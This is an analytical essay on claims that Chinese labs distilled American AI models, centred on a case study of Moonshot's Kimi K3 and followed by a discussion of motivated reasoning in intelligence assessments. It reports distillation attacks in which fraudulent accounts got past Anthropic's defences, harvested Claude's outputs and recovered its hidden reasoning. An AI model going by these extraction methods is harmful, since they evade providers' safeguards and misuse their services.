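Rawat and colleagues also tried their method on three models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. One author works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation and supported the research with gifts. These ties could bias the work, but the code is public and one of the three models is OpenAI's own.

The result is clearest for Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Compared with its November 2024 preview version, QwQ had improved more at predicting R1's text than at predicting any other candidate's. The dates fit, since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and Alibaba released QwQ-32B in March.

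For R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. A second test uses o1's habit of writing unusual characters, such as symbols outside the basic English set. It measures how much a student's advantage over its reference shrinks when plain codes replace those characters. The effect was 0.06 to 0.07 in four small models the researchers had deliberately trained on o1's outputs, at most 0.04 in models they didn't expect to have learned from o1, and 0.94 in R1. An effect that far above the known cases is itself suspicious. R1's reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and less capable model, so part of the difference may only reflect R1 being better in general at handling unusual characters.

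OpenAI's gpt-oss models have no suitable earlier version, so the researchers used the much older GPT-2 XL as the reference. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest. This could mean that OpenAI trained gpt-oss on their outputs, that all these models share traits that began with o1, or that GPT-2 XL was useless as a reference. The paper calls the conclusion about gpt-oss "highly uncertain" and describes all three results as a preliminary exploration.

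### Models that call themselves Claude

Another company's model may say that it is Claude because it trained on Claude's text and learned which words tend to occur together, including Claude's name. Lambert, who builds open models, gives this explanation in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* for a behaviour that people often treat as a confession.

That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how the text got into the training data. Conversations with Claude are all over the web, so a developer that collects web pages will get some without opening an account. A developer could also have trained on the outputs of an open model whose own makers had used Claude. A company that distilled Claude on purpose could easily delete Claude's name from its data.

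Suppose 60% of models deliberately distilled from Claude sometimes call themselves Claude, and 30% of other recent models do too. Seeing a model do this would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise the probability of deliberate distillation from 30% to 46%. These percentages are guesses, but the ratio could be high only if few other models did this, and nobody can establish that from a few screenshots.

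### What Anthropic's logs show

The company that runs the teacher has better evidence, because it can see who asked for the outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) divides the 16 million exchanges it reported that February among three Chinese companies. Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives the last column:

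| Company | Exchanges | Share | Tokens, on Lambert's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.9% | 1.5 billion to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 20.5% | 34 billion to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 78.5% | 130 billion to 325 billion |

Anthropic attributed the traffic using internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

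The pattern of use matters more than the number of accounts, which proves little because 16 million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts is only about 670 each. According to Anthropic, variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across coordinated accounts. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which is useful for training a reasoning model and has few other obvious uses.

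Outsiders can confirm very little of Anthropic's announcement. They can check when MiniMax and Anthropic released their models and whether MiniMax's public plans fit the timing Anthropic describes, but not who owned the accounts, because the announcement gives totals and descriptions without logs. Anthropic also had to judge which requests were for distillation, since it says one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

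An auditor bound to secrecy could examine a random sample of the accounts and report how many of the attributions the evidence supports. The other companies that saw the activity could publish their own counts. Even then, the logs would be evidence only that someone collected Claude's outputs. Determining whether a particular model was trained on those outputs would require the accused company's training records.

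Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports export controls, and it says the findings strengthen the case for those controls. It therefore had a motive to publish, but its account is detailed enough that it would be embarrassed if a partner or former employee contradicted it. Large-scale collection probably took place.

### How much ability distillation explains

Anthropic went further and said that the rapid advances of these laboratories "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It can't establish that from its logs, because a company can gain little from millions of answers or a lot from a few thousand good ones.

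Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for a model such as V4 and thinks a small team was probably experimenting. But he wrote in Interconnects that the other two companies' combined total, which he estimates at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. By comparison, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, came to about 20 billion tokens. His estimate depends on a guess about the length of an exchange and doesn't account for how much of the text was worth keeping.

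There is good evidence that distillation can quickly improve a weak model. In Rawat and colleagues' experiments, a model with 3 billion weights went from 39.8% to 53.4% on a mathematics test after training on about 1,000 answers from gpt-oss-120b. But five of their 24 student models did not improve enough to be kept in the study, and a small model has much more to learn from a good teacher than a model near the frontier does.

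Lambert argues that distillation matters mostly at an early stage of post-training, when a developer needs examples to get started in a new area. Most of the work comes afterwards, in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts and another model's answers are of limited use. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that developers can increasingly learn from open models, so he thinks distillation is becoming less important.

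The researcher who blogs as beren similarly argues that Chinese companies distil because it is cheaper than paying experts to write examples, and that they could hire experts in China if they lost access to American models. He points to DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason without worked examples.

R1-Zero shows that a developer can do reinforcement learning without a teacher model. But it's weaker evidence about the whole training process, because outsiders don't know how much of its base model's training data came from other companies' models. The final R1 did start from examples, because R1-Zero's output was less readable. Lambert and beren also have a stake, because restrictions on distillation would hurt them. Lambert has used other models' outputs to build Olmo, and beren's company, Zyphra, distils too.

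On balance, the sceptics have the better case against the strong claim that Chinese developers would stall without American models to distil. Distillation almost certainly saves them time and money, because otherwise they would have little reason to go to so much trouble to do it, but nobody has shown how many months it saves. Training the same model twice, with and without the American model's outputs, would measure this directly. Outsiders can run that test on small models, but only the frontier developers have the data and chips to run it on frontier models.

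An easier test would be to watch whether Chinese models fall further behind after American companies block the accounts, though outsiders wouldn't know how well the blocking had worked. Export controls and new training methods would also affect the gap.

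## A case in full: Kimi K3, July to September 2026

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to publish the weights by July 27. Over the next eleven weeks, Moonshot, journalists, government officials and two American competitors made claims about how good K3 was, which chips Moonshot had used to train it, and whose models' outputs Moonshot had trained it on.

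### July 16: Moonshot's own scores

Moonshot had customers to win and, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *On Kimi K3* by the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi), planned to list in Hong Kong within six months. Even so, it conceded in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 was weaker overall than two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

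Outsiders could rerun the tests that day because K3 was available through Moonshot's service. The official leaderboard for DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, provided an immediate check. Moonshot reported 67.5% using its own scaffold, and K3 scored 67.3% on the leaderboard with a different one.

The comparisons with Fable 5 are less reliable. Fable 5 has safeguards that can pass a request to a weaker model, which Moonshot calls a fallback. K3 scored 42% on SWE-Marathon and Fable 5 scored 35%, but Moonshot disclosed that fallbacks had affected 35% of Fable 5's tasks. The model card released with the weights, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, has a longer table. It gives Fable 5 scores on 41 tests, counting only the version with tools when a test has two versions, and K3 wins 15 of them. Six of those wins are by one point or less. In two others, SWE-Marathon and Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 fell back on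 at least 35% of tasks. That leaves seven clearer wins, one of them on a benchmark that Moonshot built.

At launch, scaling01 noticed that Moonshot had left out tests of hacking, biology and serious mathematics. K3 soon did badly on outside tests in two of those three areas.

Some journalists made broader claims than Moonshot did. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported a claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" Opus 4.8 and Sol. Moonshot had used those words about a single experiment, in which models had up to 24 hours to speed up the low-level code for four calculations.

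### July 17 to 21: the first outside tests

Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the day after the launch, relying on user votes collected by Arena. K3 led Arena's ranking for web-page code with a score of 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 48-point lead means users would prefer K3's page about 57% of the time. But the same article also reports Epoch AI's results on the hardest level of FrontierMath, where K3 solved about 39% of the problems and some American models solved close to 90%.

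Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave the model a score of 57 on its overall index, about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On a private benchmark of office work, K3 came second to Fable 5. This is good evidence for Moonshot's claims about practical work, because Moonshot couldn't have trained K3 on those tasks.

But K3 was slow and expensive in that test. It took nearly an hour per task, about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5, and cost $10.57, more than Opus 4.8. Axios had reported that K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8. Both claims can be right if Axios meant the price per token, since K3 uses a lot of tokens.

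The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. Using Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 put K3 between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind the American frontier. A preliminary score on Epoch AI's index gave an estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months, or about six months with fitted trend lines. The longer estimates are more convincing as a measure of general ability, because Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight to programming and tool use, which are K3's strengths.

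### July 22: the White House's accusations

On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, alleged on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop K3. CyberScoop quotes him as saying the company had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models. He also accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3.

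The administration stood to gain if people believed him. K3 had just embarrassed officials who said that America was well ahead, and theft would explain its success and justify penalties. On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions over stolen intellectual property could follow within weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Chinese open models "excellent" and urged the government to let American firms use them. Nvidia also had a stake, because those firms would need chips to run the models.

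Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, declined to confirm the distillation. He had an obvious reason to confirm it if he could, so his refusal slightly suggests that OpenAI had no solid evidence about K3 at that point, though he may just have been cautious.

Outsiders had almost no evidence they could use to check the chip allegation. Moonshot ran some of its benchmarks on H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, but a company can train a model on one kind of chip and test it on another. K3's weights are in a 4-bit format that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the GB300, handle directly, but this is also weak evidence because developers can simulate the format on older chips during training. Rental contracts or delivery records from Thailand would be much better evidence, but nobody has published any.

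### Could K3 have learned from Fable 5 in 37 days?

Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically to the distillation charge, saying that Fable 5 went public on July 1, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). scaling01 counted 37 days, and Axios also dates Fable 5 to June. Neither figure rules out distillation, because a developer can add another model's outputs near the end of training.

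The estimates below count 6 FLOP per weight per token. K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many tokens it trained on, so the first row uses DeepSeek V4 Pro's 33 trillion. The rows on collection and fine-tuning assume 20 billion tokens, roughly what the open model Olmo 3 used for fine-tuning. The estimates also assume Nvidia H100 chips at 35% utilisation.

| Stage | What it would take | Could it follow Fable 5's launch? |
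|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 19,000 chips for 37 days, or 46,000 for 15 | Very unlikely |
| Collecting Fable 5's answers | 3 to 8 days | Yes, in either window |
| Fine-tuning on those answers | About 5 hours on 2,048 chips | Yes, in either window |
| Reinforcement learning with Fable 5 as a judge | Days to weeks | A short run, yes |

The collection time assumes that Moonshot drew answers from Claude at the average rate Anthropic says it did between May and July, about 250,000 exchanges a day, and that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which is Lambert's guess. Safeguards on Fable 5 might have slowed collection.

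Pre-training K3 within the window is arithmetically possible, but it would have left no time for anything else. According to thezvi, K3's training data also stops in early 2026, which suggests that pre-training was under way or finished before Fable 5 came out. Fable 5 could therefore have influenced the late stages of K3's training, but hardly its pre-training.

Moonshot's footnotes show that it had some access to Fable 5 before July 16. Moonshot describes running the model on several benchmarks, including SWE-Marathon, where "our evaluation" met fallbacks on 35% of tasks. For the code-speed experiment, Moonshot says a third party ran Fable 5. Testing a competitor's model is normal and isn't distillation, but this access means Moonshot can't argue that it never had the chance to distill Fable 5.

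Selected organisations had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, since April. A leak from one of them could have given Moonshot three months of access instead of five weeks, but Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against that model. Earlier Opus models are a simpler explanation for any resemblance to Claude, since they had been on sale for months and Anthropic had already accused Moonshot in February of collecting Claude's answers.

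Several experts quoted by Shen objected that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. That objection is about whether distillation is theft, not whether it happened.

### July 23: the joint hacking tests

The day after Kratsios's post, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI belongs to the administration that had just accused Moonshot, but UK AISI, which shared the work, had less to gain from an American lead.

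| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target | | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| "The Last Ones", average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| "The Last Ones", completed attempts | | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

The 76% comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that Mythos Preview was the first to get through. K3 did not gain full control in any of the 41 tasks, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, still far below the American average.

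The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the table compares underlying ability, not what ordinary customers can get. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The testers ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. K3's estimated overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone and is more uncertain than the other models'.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness at hacking. Mowshowitz had relayed the same idea before the results came out: if K3 was trained mainly on Fable 5's outputs, and Fable 5 refuses hacking tasks, K3 would have had few examples to learn from. But K3 was also far behind on FrontierMath, and Fable 5 has no reason to refuse mathematics problems. A general weakness on the hardest tasks would explain both results, regardless of which model K3 was distilled from.

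### July 27: the weights

When Kratsios made his accusation, nobody outside Moonshot could inspect K3. Two days before the deadline, the Hugging Face page *Kimi-K3* (2026) still showed a countdown. Moonshot then published the weights, a technical report and some of its software, as described in The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

The release settled the question of size. K3 has 896 experts in each of 92 layers, and the dimensions in the model card imply about 33 million weights per expert:

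> 896 × 92 × 33 million ≈ 2.7 trillion

Attention and other shared parts account for the rest of the 2.8 trillion. The release also corrected a popular estimate of how many weights K3 uses for each token. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* noted that Moonshot hadn't disclosed this number at launch. Mowshowitz inferred about 50 billion from the fact that K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts. The real figure is 104 billion, because every token also passes through the shared parts. An estimate of the training cost based on the lower number would have been too low by a factor of two.

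NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* page lists the amount of training data as undisclosed, so outsiders still can't calculate the cost or check Moonshot's claim that K3's design and training are about 2.5 times as efficient as those of its predecessor, K2. If Moonshot goes public in Hong Kong, its prospectus may give spending figures.

No one seems to have published a provenance test of K3's weights. Testing for shared weights would require Fable 5's weights, which are secret, and Kratsios didn't allege that Moonshot had copied them. Testing for distillation would be difficult because Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning.

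The release did make better ability tests possible. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI had said it would run K3 through its 70 narrow hacking tests once the weights were public. But the preliminary assessment from July is still the only test of K3 on NIST's list of CAISI's publications.

### September: what the accusers' records add

On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge and defended distillation as a common technique. It is common, but that doesn't rebut the specific charge of using fraudulent accounts to collect a competitor's outputs.

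Anthropic published the most detailed evidence that month in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The company attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, nearly seven times the number it reported in February. It also alleges that Moonshot sent its own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers as though they came from Kimi. Anthropic says Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. Moonshot then allegedly saved some of the exchanges and recovered Claude's hidden reasoning from them to train its models.

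Anthropic can see the requests that reached Claude, but it can't see Moonshot's servers. If a customer's next message responded to Claude's answer, Anthropic could infer that the customer had received it. It is harder to tell from outside whether Moonshot trained K3 on the saved exchanges. Anthropic had the same motives to accuse Moonshot as it had in February, though accusing it also meant admitting that thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past Anthropic's defences.

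These records support part of what Kratsios said and weaken another part. Moonshot's alleged system for extracting reasoning resembles the "internal platform" he described, though he may have heard about it from Anthropic. But the vast majority of the 300,000 requests went to Opus. Anthropic also says that only one of the distillation cases in its report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it describes attempts on Fable in the Z.ai case. It doesn't report any use of Fable 5 by Moonshot, though it had every reason to if it had found any. Moonshot could still have bought Fable 5's answers from a reseller, but the public evidence suggests that Opus was the more likely teacher.

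If Moonshot was passing requests to Claude in July, the early tests of K3 should be rechecked, because Artificial Analysis and others reached the model through Moonshot's service. Anthropic doesn't allege that testers' requests were passed to Claude, but rerunning the main tests on the downloaded weights would remove the doubt. Customers who kept their old replies could also measure the probability the published model assigns to them, which should usually be lower for text written by Claude than for text written by a Kimi model.

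On September 30 OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. Ruberry's report of the accusation included no supporting evidence. OpenAI has its own account logs, so its accusation could independently confirm that Moonshot collects competitors' outputs. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI published the number of exchanges and explained what it had learned since July, when Brockman declined to comment.

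### Where each claim stands

| Claim | Made by | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| K3 is close to the best American models at coding and office work | Moonshot | Confirmed by outsiders, though K3 is slow and costly to run |
| K3 erased America's lead | Axios | Disputed, and contradicted by tests of mathematics and hacking |
| K3 has 2.8 trillion weights | Moonshot | Confirmed, since anyone can check the files |
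| K3's design and training are 2.5 times as efficient as K2's | Moonshot | Untested |
| Moonshot collected Claude's outputs on a large scale | Anthropic | Supported by one side's records |
| Moonshot served Claude's answers as Kimi's | Anthropic | Supported by one side's records |
| Moonshot distilled OpenAI's models | OpenAI | Untested |
| Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to make K3 | Kratsios | Disputed: there was time to do it, but Anthropic's published records point to Opus |
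| Moonshot used GB300 chips in Thailand | Kratsios | Untested |

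## Motivated reasoning in assessments of rivals

Some of the people who misjudged Kimi K3 probably believed what they said. In motivated reasoning, people weigh evidence to reach a conclusion they want, often without noticing, and then report it sincerely. This differs from lying, in which the speaker knows the claim is false, and from selective disclosure, in which a company makes true statements but hides results that would undermine them.

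Access to records can expose a lie, and a full list of results can expose selective disclosure. Neither helps much when an expert has seen all the evidence and misread it, and such an expert may even be glad to share the records.

### How people reach the conclusions they want

Kunda (1990) argues in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people can't believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support. Their search for support is biased because they recall the facts and rules that help without noticing that they have left others out, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity". An American engineer who wants to believe that a Chinese rival copied its way to success will easily remember the fraudulent accounts, but may not think of the rival's published inventions.

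According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they welcome and "Must I believe this?" about claims they don't. They can usually answer yes to the first question because almost any claim has some evidence for it, and no to the second because almost any evidence has a flaw.

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, showed the effect with a logic puzzle. They told 44 students whether their emotions were strong or mild, then asked them to test a rule such as "everyone with mild emotions died early". Each of four cards represented a person, with their emotions on one side and an early or late death on the other. Only the cards marked "mild" and "late death" could disprove that rule. Among students whose own early death the rule implied, 46% picked the right pair, compared with 10% of those it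 didn't threaten. Wanting a claim to be false made people better at testing it, so a hostile reader can be useful. But it becomes a problem when people make that effort only for claims they dislike.

### A famous experiment and its critics

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't. They varied which research method went with which finding, so that neither side always had the better study. The students rated how convincing each one was, from −8 to 8:

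| Study's finding | Supporters' rating | Opponents' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Executions deter murder | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| Executions don't deter murder | −1.8 | 0.1 |

After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty said they had become more favourable to it and opponents said they had become more hostile, so the same mixed evidence seemed to have widened their disagreement.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment online and got the same pattern of ratings. But they doubt that the evidence polarized anyone, because the original study relied on people's own reports of how their views had changed. In three experiments, including one on gun control with 2,122 Americans, they randomly assigned people to see different evidence and compared their views afterwards. People moved towards the evidence if they moved at all.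 *Confronting Core Issues* describes a harder test, in which a language model wrote arguments against each participant's most deeply held positions. Participants hardened their views only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. Publishing evidence against a popular belief about a rival is therefore usually worth doing, provided it doesn't read as an insult.

The ratings themselves don't prove bias either, because an unbiased reader can trust the same methods far more when they give the expected answer. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a Chinese model trails its American rivals, and thinks a new tester is equally likely to be perfectly reliable or to be guessing at random. The reader should raise the probability that the tester is reliable from 50% to 64% if the tester reports that the model trails, and lower it to 17% if the tester reports the opposite.

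*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) describes an experiment that separates the two explanations. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on nine politically charged topics, such as crime and climate change, by giving a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. For each question, they then got a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from either a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and they had to judge which.

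Because they had called both directions equally likely, the message told them nothing about its source. In Thaler's model:

> log odds that the source is truthful = prior log odds + log of the likelihood ratio + susceptibility × motive

The motive term measures how much more attractive the message is if true than if false, and susceptibility measures how strongly that attraction sways a person. Here the likelihood ratio is 1, so its logarithm is zero and an unbiased person wouldn't change their belief. But people rated a message that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than one that didn't. The result replicated in a second sample a year later.

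A bias of that size is moderate, but it could add up. If trust averages 50%, a 9-point gap means 54.5% for welcome messages and 45.5% for unwelcome ones. Either message then shifts belief towards the preferred answer as much as real evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would. If the bias worked the same way each time, which nobody has shown, ten such messages would raise belief in the preferred answer from 50% to 86%, even though none of them carried any information.

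Thaler measured an average over many people, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular official or engineer is biased or has an honest difference in starting beliefs. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) review the field in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* and conclude that it still lacks a clear way to tell whether a given bias comes from motivation. They think the best predictor of motivated reasoning may be how central a belief is to a person's identity. Intelligence doesn't seem to make the problem worse. In *Bayesian or biased?*, people who did better on a test of analytic thinking held political beliefs closer to what an unbiased calculation would give.

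### The missile gap

Governments have made the same kind of error about rivals, and declassified records show how two of the costliest ones developed. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies tried to forecast how many intercontinental missiles it would build. Their joint National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958 said it could have 500 by 1961 or 1962. By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so much that the next estimate printed rival forecasts:

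| Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, August 1960 | 200 |
| CIA forecast, August 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy forecast, August 1960 | 50 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 launchers |

Later evidence put the number of launchers at operational bases at about four. Even the lowest forecast was about 12 times that number, and the Air Force's was 50 times.

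The forecasts matched the services' budget interests. The Air Force ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, and a large Soviet force justified more of both. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, and the Navy had its own missile submarines to pay for. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap" in 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also wanted Americans to believe in it, and boasted of turning out missiles like sausages.

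Honest error explains part of the mistake. The agencies had photographs of only a fraction of Soviet territory, so they estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce. The Soviet Union had chosen to build very few of its clumsy first missile and wait for a better one. But ignorance alone doesn't explain why the services' errors matched their interests so closely. The Army and Navy, whose estimates were the most accurate, also had a stake in the answer.

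Photographs from Corona spy satellites, which first succeeded in August 1960, corrected the estimate within about a year. Launch sites were large and hard to disguise, and analysts could check each mission's findings against the next. The Air Force still kept its figure at least twice as high as the other agencies'. The correction didn't reverse the policy either, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

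### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 another National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

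The White House was already arguing for Saddam Hussein's removal, but intelligence analysts had a different incentive. They had underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War and had failed to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001, so missing a threat would have been worse for them than raising a false alarm. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. Neither the committee nor the presidential commission that reported in 2005 found that officials had pressured analysts to change their conclusions, though the commission said the analysts worked in an environment that discouraged scepticism about the conventional wisdom.

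Before the war, the State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear weapons programme, and specialists at the Energy Department thought the aluminium tubes central to the case were probably not for enriching uranium. The intelligence estimate, which turned out to be mistaken, recorded both objections, but the public version dropped many of its caveats. A later Senate report found that officials' public statements had also failed to convey the agencies' disagreements.

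United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on March 7, 2003 the head of the UN's nuclear agency reported no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. This new evidence changed little, partly because many analysts had come to treat a lack of evidence as proof of good concealment. Inspections can't change the mind of someone who counts both an empty warehouse and a full one as signs of a hidden arsenal. Saddam made this worse by staying ambiguous about his weapons, because he wanted to deter Iran.

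Anyone with a model's weights can check a claim about its size, but a claim of secret distillation is hard to disprove. Jang and colleagues were right to warn that failing to detect a teacher model doesn't prove there wasn't one. However, an accuser who cites that warning after every negative test has made the charge impossible to refute.

### The White House memo and Lambert's reply

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios issued a White House memo on distillation, three months before he accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. In the memo, he alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems" by foreign entities based mainly in China, and promised to share intelligence with American developers and explore ways to punish those responsible. The memo named no companies (Defense One, 2026). It came three weeks before a planned summit between the American and Chinese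 presidents, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reported that China was narrowing the gap in AI at the time.

The memo also said that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can look comparable on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. It is comfortable for an American official to believe both that China's success comes from theft and that it isn't quite real. Both could be true, but the weaker the copies are, the less of a threat copying poses, apart from the sales that American companies lose to cheap imitations.

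Lebovic (2026) tested the second belief the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*. He reported private trials in which models had to find and exploit ten real, non-public vulnerabilities. Z.ai's GLM 5.1, which accusers said had learned from Claude Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 but lost to two newer American models. If GLM 5.1 really was distilled from Opus 4.6, the result rules out the claim that a student model must be worse than its teacher at everything, but one set of hacking tasks can't show that distilled models match their teachers in general.

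Lambert replied to the wider campaign in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. He accepts that some Chinese laboratories broke into or misused American services, and wants it stopped. But he argues that officials should call this misconduct "jailbreaking or abuse", because distillation is an ordinary technique. He points out that Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and that Elon Musk, asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, answered "Partly." Lambert fears that hasty rules could make it legally risky for Americans to use Chinese open models. He also fears that replacing those models would take at least six months, and that many researchers would have moved to closed ones by then.

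Lambert has a stake in this conclusion because he also distils models, but his distinction is a good one. A rule against fraudulent accounts would cover the conduct Anthropic described without restricting researchers who use other models' outputs lawfully. He and Kratsios disagree much less about what happened than about what to call it and how to respond.

### One set of facts, several policies

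The evidence about China's progress is fairly stable. Chinese models trail by some months, their developers have less computing power, and some of them collected American models' outputs on a large scale. People draw very different policies from it:

- **Tighter export controls.** IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, from a think tank, asks the White House to follow its memo with policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.
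- **Faster racing.** A presidential memorandum described in The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* treats protection from distillation and rapid military adoption as parts of one programme.
- **Looser rules.** The U.S. government's *Winning the Race* (2025), its national plan for AI, treats regulation as a burden on a country in a contest.
- **A negotiated pause.** If Chinese developers rely on American models, a slowdown in America would slow China as well, so supporters of a pause can argue that it would cost less than people fear.

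Disagreement like this doesn't prove that anyone is biased, since people can agree on facts and want different things. A better test is to ask what each party would say if the facts changed. The table gives arguments that each could make:

| Party | If China is close behind | If China is far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter of export controls | Controls are urgent | Controls are working |
| American developer opposed to regulation | Rules would hand China the lead | Light rules produced the lead |
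| Chip seller | Controls have failed, so lift them | China is no threat, so lift them |
| Supporter of a pause | The race is too dangerous to continue | America can afford to slow down |
| Sceptic of AI progress | Anyone can copy these models, so the spending is wasted | Reports that China had caught up were hype |

Each argument is reasonable on its own. But a party that would use both isn't basing its policy on the size of the gap, and its estimates of the gap deserve less trust because its plans don't depend on getting them right. Readers can ask any of these parties to say in advance what size of gap would change its mind.

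#### Developers

Anthropic's claim that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models goes beyond the evidence in its logs, and it flatters the company's own engineers. The opposite claim is no better supported. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, credits Chinese breakthroughs to high-quality domestic data and better algorithms. The algorithms are public and impressive, but most of the data is not public, so outsiders can't check how much of it came from American models. The article also cites Chinese models' popularity with developers as evidence of innovation, although their low prices would explain much of that popularity.

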